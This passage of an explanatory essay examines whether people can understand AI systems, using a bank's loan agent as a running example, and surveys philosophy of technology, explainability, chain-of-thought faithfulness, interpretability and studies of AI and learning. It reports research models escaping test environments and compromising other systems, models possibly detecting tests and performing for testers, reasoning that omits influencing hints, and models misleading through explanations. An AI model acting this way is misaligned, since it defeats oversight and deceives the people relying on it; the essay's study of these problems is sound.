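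*Introduction to Simondon*, published in *Radical Philosophy*, objects that this programme takes a position of power for granted and puts too much faith in the neutrality of political institutions. This matters in the bank example because the officer could spend a year of evenings studying machine learning and still have the same 120 files to handle each day.

### Warm rooms and sleepwalkers

Albert Borgmann, an American philosopher, argues that people put up with not knowing how a device works because not knowing is comfortable. He calls this pattern the device paradigm. In his sense, a device consists of a commodity, which is what people want from it, and the machinery that produces the commodity. As devices improve, the commodity becomes easier to get and the machinery moves out of sight.

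Borgmann's example is heating. A family with a wood stove has to chop wood and tend the fire, and they gather in the room with the stove. Central heating warms every room without any work from them, so they go off to their own rooms. They know less about where the heat comes from, but Borgmann cares more about the shared work and company that went with the fire. He uses the term "focal things" for things that matter to people in this way and depend on a practice. At the bank, the commodity is a lending decision. The machinery used to include a conversation, in which an officer might have learned without asking that roofers earn their money in summer.

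Many people would happily swap the conversation for a quick answer, just as many were glad to stop chopping wood. Borgmann has shown that making something easier to get can remove an occasion for learning. Whether people should have kept that occasion is a separate question that depends on what else they do with the time.

According to a boundary 2 online review of his book *The Whale and the Reactor*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner worries that many people "willingly sleepwalk" while technology changes the world around them, a condition he calls technological somnambulism. He blames it partly on the idea that a tool is something you pick up and put down again, which makes it seem to need little thought. He also blames the distance between the people who make technologies and the people who use them, and the way new devices quietly alter ordinary routines.

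So a person could understand a machine perfectly and still be asleep in Winner's sense. Even if the officer learns exactly how the agent works, she may not notice the changes that leave the bank unable to stop using it. The bank has stopped training juniors to assess loans by hand, and it set her quota of 120 files on the assumption that the agent will always be there.

But it's less clear that thinking of technologies as tools causes the sleepwalking. Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism*, a glossary entry from the University of Texas, gives the Amish as an example of people who avoid it. They put one telephone in the middle of a community for emergencies, and they were among the quickest to take up solar power. They chose by asking whether each device served the life they wanted. That is a question about means and ends, so they seem to have taken the idea of the telephone as a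 tool more seriously than the rest of us do.

### When the device changes the aim

The Amish example assumes that people know what they want before the device arrives, but the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that they often don't. In his mediation theory, which builds on the work of the American philosopher Don Ihde, a device comes between people and the world and helps shape what they perceive and what they aim for.

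Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus apart from the mother's body, with measurements that a doctor can compare with a norm. This makes the fetus a possible patient, and the parents have to decide about further tests and perhaps about ending the pregnancy. Even parents who decline the scan have made a decision. The tool view describes the scan as a way for parents and doctors to look at a fetus, which leaves out how it gives parents a role they did not choose in advance. The title of the philosopher Redaelli's *From tool to mediator* expresses this contrast.

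For the loan officer, the change might be in vocabulary. Suppose each draft opens by labeling the applicant's income "stable" or "unstable". Before the agent came, she thought of roofers as people who do well in summer. After six months of drafts, she thinks of them as people with unstable incomes, and refusing them has begun to seem prudent. She could know everything about the software and still not notice this change in her own thinking.

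Mediation theory gives the best account of what is left out when a machine is described only by its use. People who describe a machine this way may still learn the rest. A midwife may regard an ultrasound scanner purely as an instrument and still know how it affects anxious parents, because she has seen it hundreds of times. The theory also applies to spectacles and hammers, so it can't by itself explain why AI should be especially hard to understand.

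### An explanation for the roofer

Explainable AI is research that tries to give people reasons for a system's outputs. In *Openness and Closure*, Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025) ask whether it could turn AI into something like Simondon's open machine, using credit as an example.

In their version, the system first shows the applicant which factors led to the decision, such as income, credit history or risk of default. It then shows where it got the data, how it processed them and what criteria it used to weigh them. The applicant can also test how changes, such as a higher income, would have affected the decision. Eventually he might negotiate with the bank, or join other people in demanding that it change its rules. He might even doubt that banks should automate lending at all.

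The roofer would get his answer when the screen showed that "income" meant income from December to February. If the bank only listed the factors, it would tell him that his income was too low. That explanation would be true, but he would know hardly more about his case than before he phoned.

Morato and colleagues think an explanation succeeds only if it changes how the recipient pictures and deals with the system. In one of their examples, a user asks ChatGPT to explain how it counted the days between two dates, and it shows the Python code it used. This helps people who read Python, and it may dispel some others' belief that the program thinks like a person. But for everyone else, the code is a second thing they don't understand. Oversimplifying is no better, because it can create "a misleading sense of control" and leave people as dependent on specialists as before.

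The article's plain-language summary calls the danger "an illusion of understanding" and gives the example of scholarly papers with AI-generated summaries. A footnote says that this summary is itself AI-generated and was checked and accepted on the author's side. This may be a joke, but a reader who stopped at the summary couldn't tell whether it was good, and the officer is in roughly the same position with the covering letters.

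Morato and colleagues also distinguish understanding a system from being able to change it. Most explanation methods don't let users modify anything, and most platforms discourage people from gaming them. The article describes judges who use risk-scoring software and call-centre staff who use customer databases as working with these systems every day but knowing little about them. It adds that software developers can be in the same position when each handles only a disconnected piece of the work.

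This position is more careful than Simondon's, and it gives less support to the claim that the attitude prevents understanding. The obstacles it describes include poor education, inaccessible designs and companies with reasons to keep users out. A bank employee could admire the agent as a piece of engineering and still face all of them.

### Cameras, aspirin and neural networks

People use many things well without understanding them. Holtgrave's photographer knows how to use her camera but knows hardly any optics. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody could explain how it relieved pain until John Vane did in 1971. People knew aspirin only by its use for those seventy years or so, but it still relieved many headaches.

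Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, argues that neural networks differ from earlier instruments. He sorts the history of technology into five stages, from simple extensions of the body to advanced AI, according to how each kind of device stands between people and the world. Neural networks mark the fifth stage, and he sees a significant break between them and earlier AI. They are partly autonomous, and people can't predict their outputs or see how the networks arrive at them. Vacura concludes that we have to rethink whether neural networks are instruments, and what being an instrument means.

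These features aren't new individually, but the combination is more unusual. A sheepdog is partly autonomous, people used aspirin before anyone knew how it worked, and no doctor can predict with certainty how a particular patient will react to a drug. But a drug can't take actions such as writing to a florist, and the shepherd is usually there to see when a sheepdog does something odd. Even if AI does break with earlier tools, people might still be able to use it well without understanding it. To find out, we need to know why they can use cameras and aspirin that way.

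A camera user sees the result almost at once, and a bad picture does little harm, so she gets hundreds of chances to connect what she did with what came out. The loan officer rarely gets this kind of feedback. If the agent approves a bad loan, she may hear about it two years later. If it refuses a good one, nobody finds out, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. The bank could learn something by lending to a random sample of the people the agent would refuse and seeing who repays, but most managers would be reluctant to do this.

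Aspirin doesn't offer good feedback either, since headaches often go away by themselves. Patients can think only about their headaches and still do well with medicines because other people check the medicines for them. Researchers run trials that compare a drug with a placebo, regulators read the results, and a pharmacist asks what else the patient is taking. So a society can contain millions of people who know aspirin only by its use, provided that it also supports some who learn more about it.

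Morato and colleagues compare openness in AI to a well-written drug label, which helps patients take a medicine safely without making it any weaker. The comparison is good, but it supports Holtgrave at least as much as Simondon. A label lists how much to take and when not to take it, but it explains very little about the chemistry and isn't meant to help the patient modify the pill. A one-line label on the loan agent, such as "Do not use for applicants with seasonal income", would have helped the roofer more than a course on neural networks.

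Relying on experts requires that somebody knows the answer, that people can reach her, and that she has no strong reason to mislead them. At the bank, the engineer knows how her company trained the model and the officer knows how roofers earn a living, but nobody has combined the two kinds of knowledge. And if engineers can't trace how a model reaches its decisions either, no expert can explain this particular refusal.

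The officer also owes the roofer a reason, which a photographer doesn't owe her sitters. Suppose a trial had shown that 90% of the applicants the agent refuses would have defaulted. That might justify using the agent, much as a trial justifies prescribing a drug, but it wouldn't explain to the roofer why the agent refused him. Practical knowledge may be enough for choosing a system and knowing when to leave it switched off, but people who have to justify single decisions to the person affected need more.

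### Does the attitude do the damage?

The philosophers describe how seeing a machine only by its use might lead to ignorance about it, but they don't compare people who have this attitude with otherwise similar people who lack it. So the attitude and the ignorance might occur together without the attitude causing the ignorance. The ignorance might even come first, because people who can't open a machine can know only its use.

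In *Technical Mentality*, Simondon blames closed objects mainly on the way they are sold, rather than on people seeing them only by their use. A manufacturer has to please a buyer before anybody drives the car, and the buyer accepts or rejects it as a whole, so the manufacturer puts the effort into what the buyer can see. The bodywork gets elegant curves, while the hollow space inside the doors rusts. The buyer chooses the car as he would choose clothes, and he would do better to think of it as a tool.

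Simondon notes in passing that passenger cars become obsolete much faster than farm tractors. Few people take a more practical view of a machine than farmers do of their tractors, and many farmers can take one apart and rebuild it because the harvest depends on it. When manufacturers began to reserve some repair software for their dealers, farmers could no longer fix certain faults themselves, though their attitude hadn't changed. This is one example and not an experiment, but it suggests that caring about a machine's use can be a very good reason to learn how it works, and that closed design can stop people who want to learn.

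Vacura's argument creates a similar difficulty for Simondon. If neural networks are opaque by nature, then the officer would not understand how they work, whatever she thought of them. To the extent that this opacity explains her ignorance, we can't blame the tool view for it.

Simondon could reply that people decide whether a machine is closed. If the bank's directors asked only how many files the agent could get through, nobody would have paid for a screen that shows which months it averaged. In this version of his claim, the people who buy the machine care only about its use, and their attitude keeps the people who work with it from understanding it. This is probably the most plausible form of the claim, but it still needs evidence, for instance from comparing banks that demanded access to the agent's calculations with banks that asked only about speed.

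### Getting to know Robin

If the problem is knowing a machine only by its use, introducing the agent as Robin, as the bank's newsletter did, might seem to solve it. People ask colleagues for reasons but don't ask tools, so the officer might well ask Robin why the roofer got a refusal.

Simondon would have disliked Robin, the loan agent. In a text from 1953, also in Alombert's collection, he separates robots from automata. A robot imitates a human being, so it needs a spectator for whom the illusion works. He counts an ancient statue that made sounds at sunrise as a robot. An automaton carries out a task by whatever method suits it. His example is a calculating machine in Paris that worked in binary, which people find exhausting, and got the same results as a person working in decimals. Robin is partly a robot, because its name and courteous letters imitate a person, and partly an automaton,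 because it does the averaging. An officer who gets to know Robin learns mostly about the imitation rather than the averaging.

Working with a machine for longer may not help much either. Simondon, in Malaspina and Rogove's 2017 translation of the 1958 book, compares machines with foreigners. He says that someone who has dealt with one foreigner, or with several in succession, tends to become hostile or infatuated, and begins to understand foreigners only by seeing how they deal with each other. This suggests that the officer would learn more from an afternoon comparing how Robin, a rival system and an older colleague handle the same roofer than from another year of working with Robin alone.

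Asking Robin could still help her if she could follow up on the answer. Robin might tell her that the roofer's income was below the threshold, or it might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. She would learn more if the bank let her change three months to twelve and run the file again. Whatever the newsletter calls the agent, she would need access to the calculation and more than four minutes to do that.

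## How far can people follow the reasoning of today's AI systems?

Suppose the bank gives the loan officer an afternoon to study the roofer's file, with access to everything the agent recorded and an engineer to help her. She could probably find out what the agent did, such as which payslips it opened and which months it averaged. It would be harder to learn why it treated three winter months as a fair sample of his income, because that choice came from a neural network. Treating the agent as a tool would not be the reason for anything she still couldn't find out.

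### Seeing every number

The agent runs on a large language model, a network that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates which word is likely to come next. Engineers write the training procedure, but not the rules that the trained network ends up following. Training gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve. An engineer can print out all of those numbers, but usually no single number stands for "seasonal work". Many numbers contribute to that idea, and each also contributes to other ideas. So she can see each step of the arithmetic and still be unable to tell the roofer, in words he would understand, why it led to a refusal.

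Opacity also depends on who is looking and how long they have. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes a kind of opacity named after the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque in this sense if the person responsible for a decision can't survey the steps from input to output in time. By this definition, the agent would be opaque to an officer with four minutes even if it kept a perfect record in plain English, because the record of one night's work might run to ninety pages. Zhou and Danks, in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, add that people with different goals need different kinds of intelligibility. For example, the engineer wants to know what to repair, and the roofer wants to know what he can dispute.

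Some AI systems are hard to understand partly because companies keep information about them secret. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, distinguishes three kinds of opacity, only one of which it considers technical. Its example is the American health insurer UnitedHealth, which fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about a system called nH Predict. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over policies, training materials and details of how its internal AI review board works, which it could do without any advance in neural network research.

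In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz makes a similar complaint about AI developers. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that outsiders had no way to discover or verify it. The officer's ignorance therefore has several causes, some of which the bank or its supplier could remove immediately.

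### What models write down

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps can influence the answer, since the model calculates each new word partly from the words already written. But the network also does many calculations that never appear as text, so the steps the officer reads may leave out something that affected the answer.

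Researchers test for such omissions by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

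Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hints, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed an answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. How far people can trust written reasoning therefore depends on the model, so the bank would have to test the one it bought.

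Using a keyword count, Young also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, the roofer is at a disadvantage because he gets the agent's covering letter and never sees its working text.

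These percentages are less reliable than they look. Young judged the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also disputes what the test measures, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that looking for particular words can mislead.

This is a reasonable objection. A colleague might glance at the roofer's file and say "looks like a refusal" before the officer works through the figures and refuses because of his income. She will probably leave the colleague out of her letter. The letter is then incomplete, but it gives a real reason for her decision. The omission matters more if the colleague's remark is why she never looked at the summer months.

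*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that the problem also occurs without planted hints. However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do. Even incomplete reasoning can be useful. If the bank finds "roofers are unreliable" in the agent's working text, it has learned something important, though it learns much less from not finding it, because the network may treat roofers as unreliable without writing that down.

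Developers may not always be able to follow their models' reasoning as well as they can now. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the reasoning of the company's new flagship model had become harder to monitor. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some safety experts fear that developers' design choices will eventually make models' reasoning unreadable.

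### Explanations after the fact, and looking inside

Another approach is to calculate an explanation after the model has produced its output. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of the input that seem to have influenced the output most. A good one might highlight the roofer's three winter payslips, which would largely answer his question. But in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) warn that such maps can give incorrect results and that people may read their own expectations into them. A map of one decision also doesn't reveal a general idea that the system applies across many, so the officer couldn't tell from it whether the agent treats ski instructors the same way in September.

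To find general ideas, researchers study the network's internals. They have done this with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game.

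Recovering a concept from a network proves that the information is there, but the network may not use it. An earlier version of the study by Schut and colleagues, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested whether AlphaZero used a concept by strengthening it inside the network. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles of the matching kind. This is much stronger evidence than a persuasive written explanation, but the test required specialists with full access to the program, and the chess concepts already had names.

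### Will anyone still ask?

All these methods need people who want to use them. In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, doubt that people will keep wanting to. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarises the editorial.

Horvitz and West name two forms of opacity. Operational opacity grows when AI systems repeatedly design and refine other AI systems. People can see that the results improve, but they lose track of how. Interactional opacity grows when AI agents deal mostly with each other and their messages drift away from ordinary language. If the loan agent and a credit bureau's agent settled on a shorthand, the officer might have a complete record of the exchange but understand none of it.

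An agent that works with someone for years may build a detailed model of her preferences, fears and need to belong, while she understands the agent less and less. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also produce what the testers expect to see.

Their subtler worry is that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". The tool view could do harm in this way even if networks are opaque by nature. How much the officer finds out depends on her interest and the bank's, within the limits of the available methods. The bank could install a screen that shows the agent's calculations, and a year later nobody might be opening it. But this is a prediction, and other attitudes could also make it come true. An officer who thinks of the agent as Robin, a colleague with a good record, may stop asking questions just as soon.

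Horvitz and West think partial understanding can be enough to catch a risk early, and they don't expect people to understand every parameter. They want researchers to study groups of agents and encourage forms of communication that people can read. They would supplement the usual benchmarks with tests closer to real use. They also propose that AI systems which contribute to their own development should produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine. Readable messages and extra explanations probably take time and computing power, so a company racing its competitors will be tempted to skip them.

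### A system that takes part in explaining itself

The proposal that systems should help to explain themselves goes furthest in Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of how models arrive at their outputs, and most of it treats the model as a specimen for researchers to open up. Kim and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, suggest that the model could take part. Their "agentic interpretability" has three ingredients:

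- The model offers help without waiting for the right question.
- The explanation develops over several turns of conversation.
- The model builds up a picture of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help her form a better picture of the model.

Suppose the officer asks Robin about the roofer. A system that only delivers outputs would repeat that his income was below the threshold. An agentic system might recognize that she knows lending but not machine learning, and explain without being asked that it had averaged three months of income and that this makes a large difference for outdoor trades. It might then show her a new file and ask her to predict the draft, to check whether she had understood.

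Kim and colleagues think people need a model's help to understand it, since models may come to use concepts no human has. In one of their examples, a version of AlphaZero that can talk works out which ideas are just beyond a chess player's understanding. It then sets puzzles to teach a new concept, and the player can ask questions. But their examples are hypothetical, and they admit that the method is hard to evaluate, because the explanation depends on the person's replies and two people rarely get the same one.

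*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that this makes it hard to reproduce results and isolate causes. Two officers at the bank who asked about the same refusal in different words might get different reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check. The bank could keep that summary on file, though it could be wrong.

### Four grandmasters

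AlphaZero can't talk, but Schut and colleagues did teach people some of its ideas. They began by finding candidates for concepts that humans lack. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity at each step *t* of the preferred line, *z*⁺ₜ, and of a rejected line, *z*⁻ₜ. They then looked for a list of numbers *v* that satisfied

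*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step,

while keeping the total size of the entries in *v* as small as possible. The inequality means that whatever *v* measures is at least as strong along the line AlphaZero prefers. Keeping the entries small pushes most of them to zero, which makes *v* more likely to capture one idea than a jumble. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

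The researchers next tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games.

Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, then studied the remaining concepts. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

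| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves the enemy king exposed, which makes a queen sacrifice possible four moves later, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

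Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Four people is a very small sample, and the players may only have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers controlled for this when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, by also training it on randomly chosen positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The scores may also understate what the players learned, since the 2023 version of the paper reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

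The study gives agentic interpretability only limited support, because AlphaZero didn't help explain the moves. The researchers chose the examples, and the players worked out the ideas from the moves. So people can learn something new from a system that only delivers outputs, if someone with access to its internals picks the right ones. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, but they didn't test this, and nobody has yet shown in this setting that conversation would teach people more.

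The bank could use the same method without the mathematics. An engineer could pick a dozen files that show how the agent handles irregular income, go through the drafts with the officer, and then test how well she predicts a new batch of drafts. She is an expert in lending, as the grandmasters are in chess, so she may need less explanation than a beginner.

### When the teacher misleads

Kim and colleagues accept that a model that knows exactly what a person doesn't know is also well placed to mislead them. Their method depends on the model cooperating, so for high-stakes work, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they recommend inspecting its internals instead. In 2025 they thought people still had time to learn from advanced models, because most of these models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception. The escapes that Holz describes don't show that any model gave a false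 explanation of itself, but they do make it riskier to assume that models will cooperate.

A model's explanation can be misleading even if the model isn't deceptive. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* warns that fluent reasons need not reflect the calculation that produced an output, and that a model may introduce further errors when it describes its own limitations. The imbalance that worries Horvitz and West makes this more serious. If Robin's model of the officer includes her fear of being unfair to tradesmen, a claim to have carefully considered seasonal work will reassure her whether or not it's true. She may end up more confident but no better informed, which is worse than being aware of her ignorance.

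Kim and colleagues propose questioning a model while altering its internals, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. If the model's account of itself doesn't match the changes, the account is flawed. This is a clever way to test a model in a laboratory, but a loan officer can't use it.

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant that runs inspection tools on a model and explains the results in ordinary language. Users don't have to write code. The explanations are based on measurements of the model, which is an improvement on asking the model about itself. But another language model writes them, so they may be fluent and still wrong.

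Chess players have an advantage here because they can play out a suggested plan and see whether it works. If Robin gives the three winter months as the reason for a refusal, the officer can do something similar, provided the bank lets her rerun the file with twelve months and nothing else changed. An approval in the new draft would be good evidence for the explanation, while another refusal would show that it was at best incomplete. She can draw either conclusion without trusting Robin's account of itself.

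### Discoveries that nobody can read

People may also fail to understand what a system produces, even if they know how it works. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter fears that AI systems will make scientific discoveries using concepts that don't correspond to ours, and report them in forms that suit other AI systems better than human readers. He distinguishes this from the problem of seeing inside a network. Mathematicians could check a proof, for example, even if the system that produced it were opaque.

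Carter uses chess as a warning. Players study computer analysis constantly and are stronger than any earlier generation, but they often follow moves they can't fully explain. People and computers once played best as partners, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. Carter writes that by 2017 a human partner added nothing to AlphaZero. He expects a similar partnership in science to be brief.

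He claims that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". This seems too strong given his own example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some seventy years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. That is a good reply, but it changes the claim, because doctors then need only evidence that the drug works, as with aspirin. An AI system's discovery would be useless if people couldn't work out how to test it, or if it sat unread among millions of others.

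*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in 2024, warns that AI tools could lead to science in which "we produce more but understand less". This could happen even if each finding is understandable on its own, because there would be too many for anyone to think through.

Carter wants archives designed for AI-generated findings, systems that specialise in explaining discoveries instead of making them, and a "translation layer" between human and AI science. He doesn't want to slow AI research down. The AlphaZero study is a small example of such translation and gives some idea of the effort involved. Schut and colleagues needed a purpose-built method and some of the best players in the world to convey parts of 13 concepts, in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. A new idea in biology would have neither advantage, and checking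 it might take years of laboratory work.

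## Do people think less and learn less when AI gives them the answer?

With more time and a better screen, the loan officer could have spotted the problem with the winter months, because she assessed loans by hand for years before the agent arrived. The bank's newest recruit has only read the agent's drafts. If that is how he learns lending, he may never find out that roofers earn their money in summer, and he won't notice when the agent overlooks it.

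Researchers can test this worry fairly directly by letting some people practise with AI, then taking it away and comparing their work with that of people who practised without it. The most useful trials also compare different ways of using AI, since a chatbot can give someone the answer or help them find it.

### Hints and answers in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the best-known trial. Nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

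The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a GPT-4 chatbot with instructions to give hints in small steps and never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

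The earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives figures that work out at roughly these average scores out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, which is about five marks in a hundred. The hint-giving chatbot more than doubled practice scores, but those pupils did no better in the exam than pupils who had never used AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the hints prevented most of the harm, but that this isn't evidence they taught anything extra. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the class had made a lot of progress.

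Bastani and colleagues conclude that many pupils were copying the plain chatbot's answers. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers put that question to it repeatedly. It could therefore have caused the harm by teaching wrong methods, but the results count against this. Pupils did worse on practice problems where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly, but there was no clear sign that they did worse on the matching exam problems. The chatbot's arithmetic errors, which pupils should have been able to catch, also hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors.

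The pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

The trial's main weakness is that the hint-giving chatbot, unlike the other, both withheld answers and had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice, so we can't tell exactly how much each of these contributed. The exam also came straight after practice, so it didn't test how much pupils would remember a month later.

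### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Adults who work with a skill every day might use AI more carefully than teenagers do. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 people who program regularly, most of them professionals or freelancers. They had to learn Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

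According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but the difference it reports is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15%.) The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check code written by AI.

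Shen and Tamkin think that running into errors did much of the teaching. The median programmer without AI encountered three errors, against one for the median programmer with AI. They also watched screen recordings of the people who had AI, and sorted most of them by how they used it:

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
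| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people with the highest scores asked for finished code, as did the people who delegated everything, but they then asked the assistant about the code until they understood it. This suggests that a finished answer does little harm to someone who then studies it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so extra effort seems to help only if it involves thinking about the code.

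However, two people are too few to prove anything, and everyone chose their own way of working. A curious programmer probably asks more questions and would also learn more without AI. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the group without AI, so even this sensible use seems to have preserved learning without improving it.

The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library. The programmers received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could, which encourages people to delegate. Someone who expected to use Trio at work for the next year might have behaved differently. But plenty of real jobs also reward speed, as the loan officer's quota of 120 files a day does. In a pilot study, the temptation was strong enough that 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway.

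### When the answers are right

The plain chatbot in the Turkish school was often wrong. Liu, Christian and colleagues avoided this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) by giving their assistant, based on GPT-5, the correct solution to every problem. Participants recruited online worked through a series of fraction problems. Those with the assistant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

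In the first experiment, with 305 people after exclusions, those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who hadn't. They also skipped more of the problems, 20% compared with 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. People who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying the AI's answers, so probably more of them remained in the AI group than in the other group.

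The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. With 585 people, the gap was six percentage points (71% against 77%), down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. The smaller gap is the better estimate, and the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fifteen minutes is also too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so the people with AI had probably just practised less, or had less patience for doing the work themselves.

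When Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant, 61% said mainly to get answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The few who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, far more than the group that never had one. Leaving an assistant unused doesn't improve anyone's fractions, so these people must have differed from the rest in some other way. The people who asked for hints may have differed too, so asking for hints may not explain their higher score.

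Participants without AI also got finished answers, because the correct solution appeared on the screen whenever anyone in either group submitted a wrong answer. People working alone saw the solution after they had tried the problem, whereas people with AI could see it before. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), a small study of data science students, suggests that the order matters. The students wrote hints for incorrect programs. Those who had AI help from the start averaged 4.75 on a later test, while those who got it only after a delay averaged 5.67, almost the same as the 5.70 of a baseline group. The comparison includes only 20 students with immediate help, whom the researchers selected to match the others' earlier scores.

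### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

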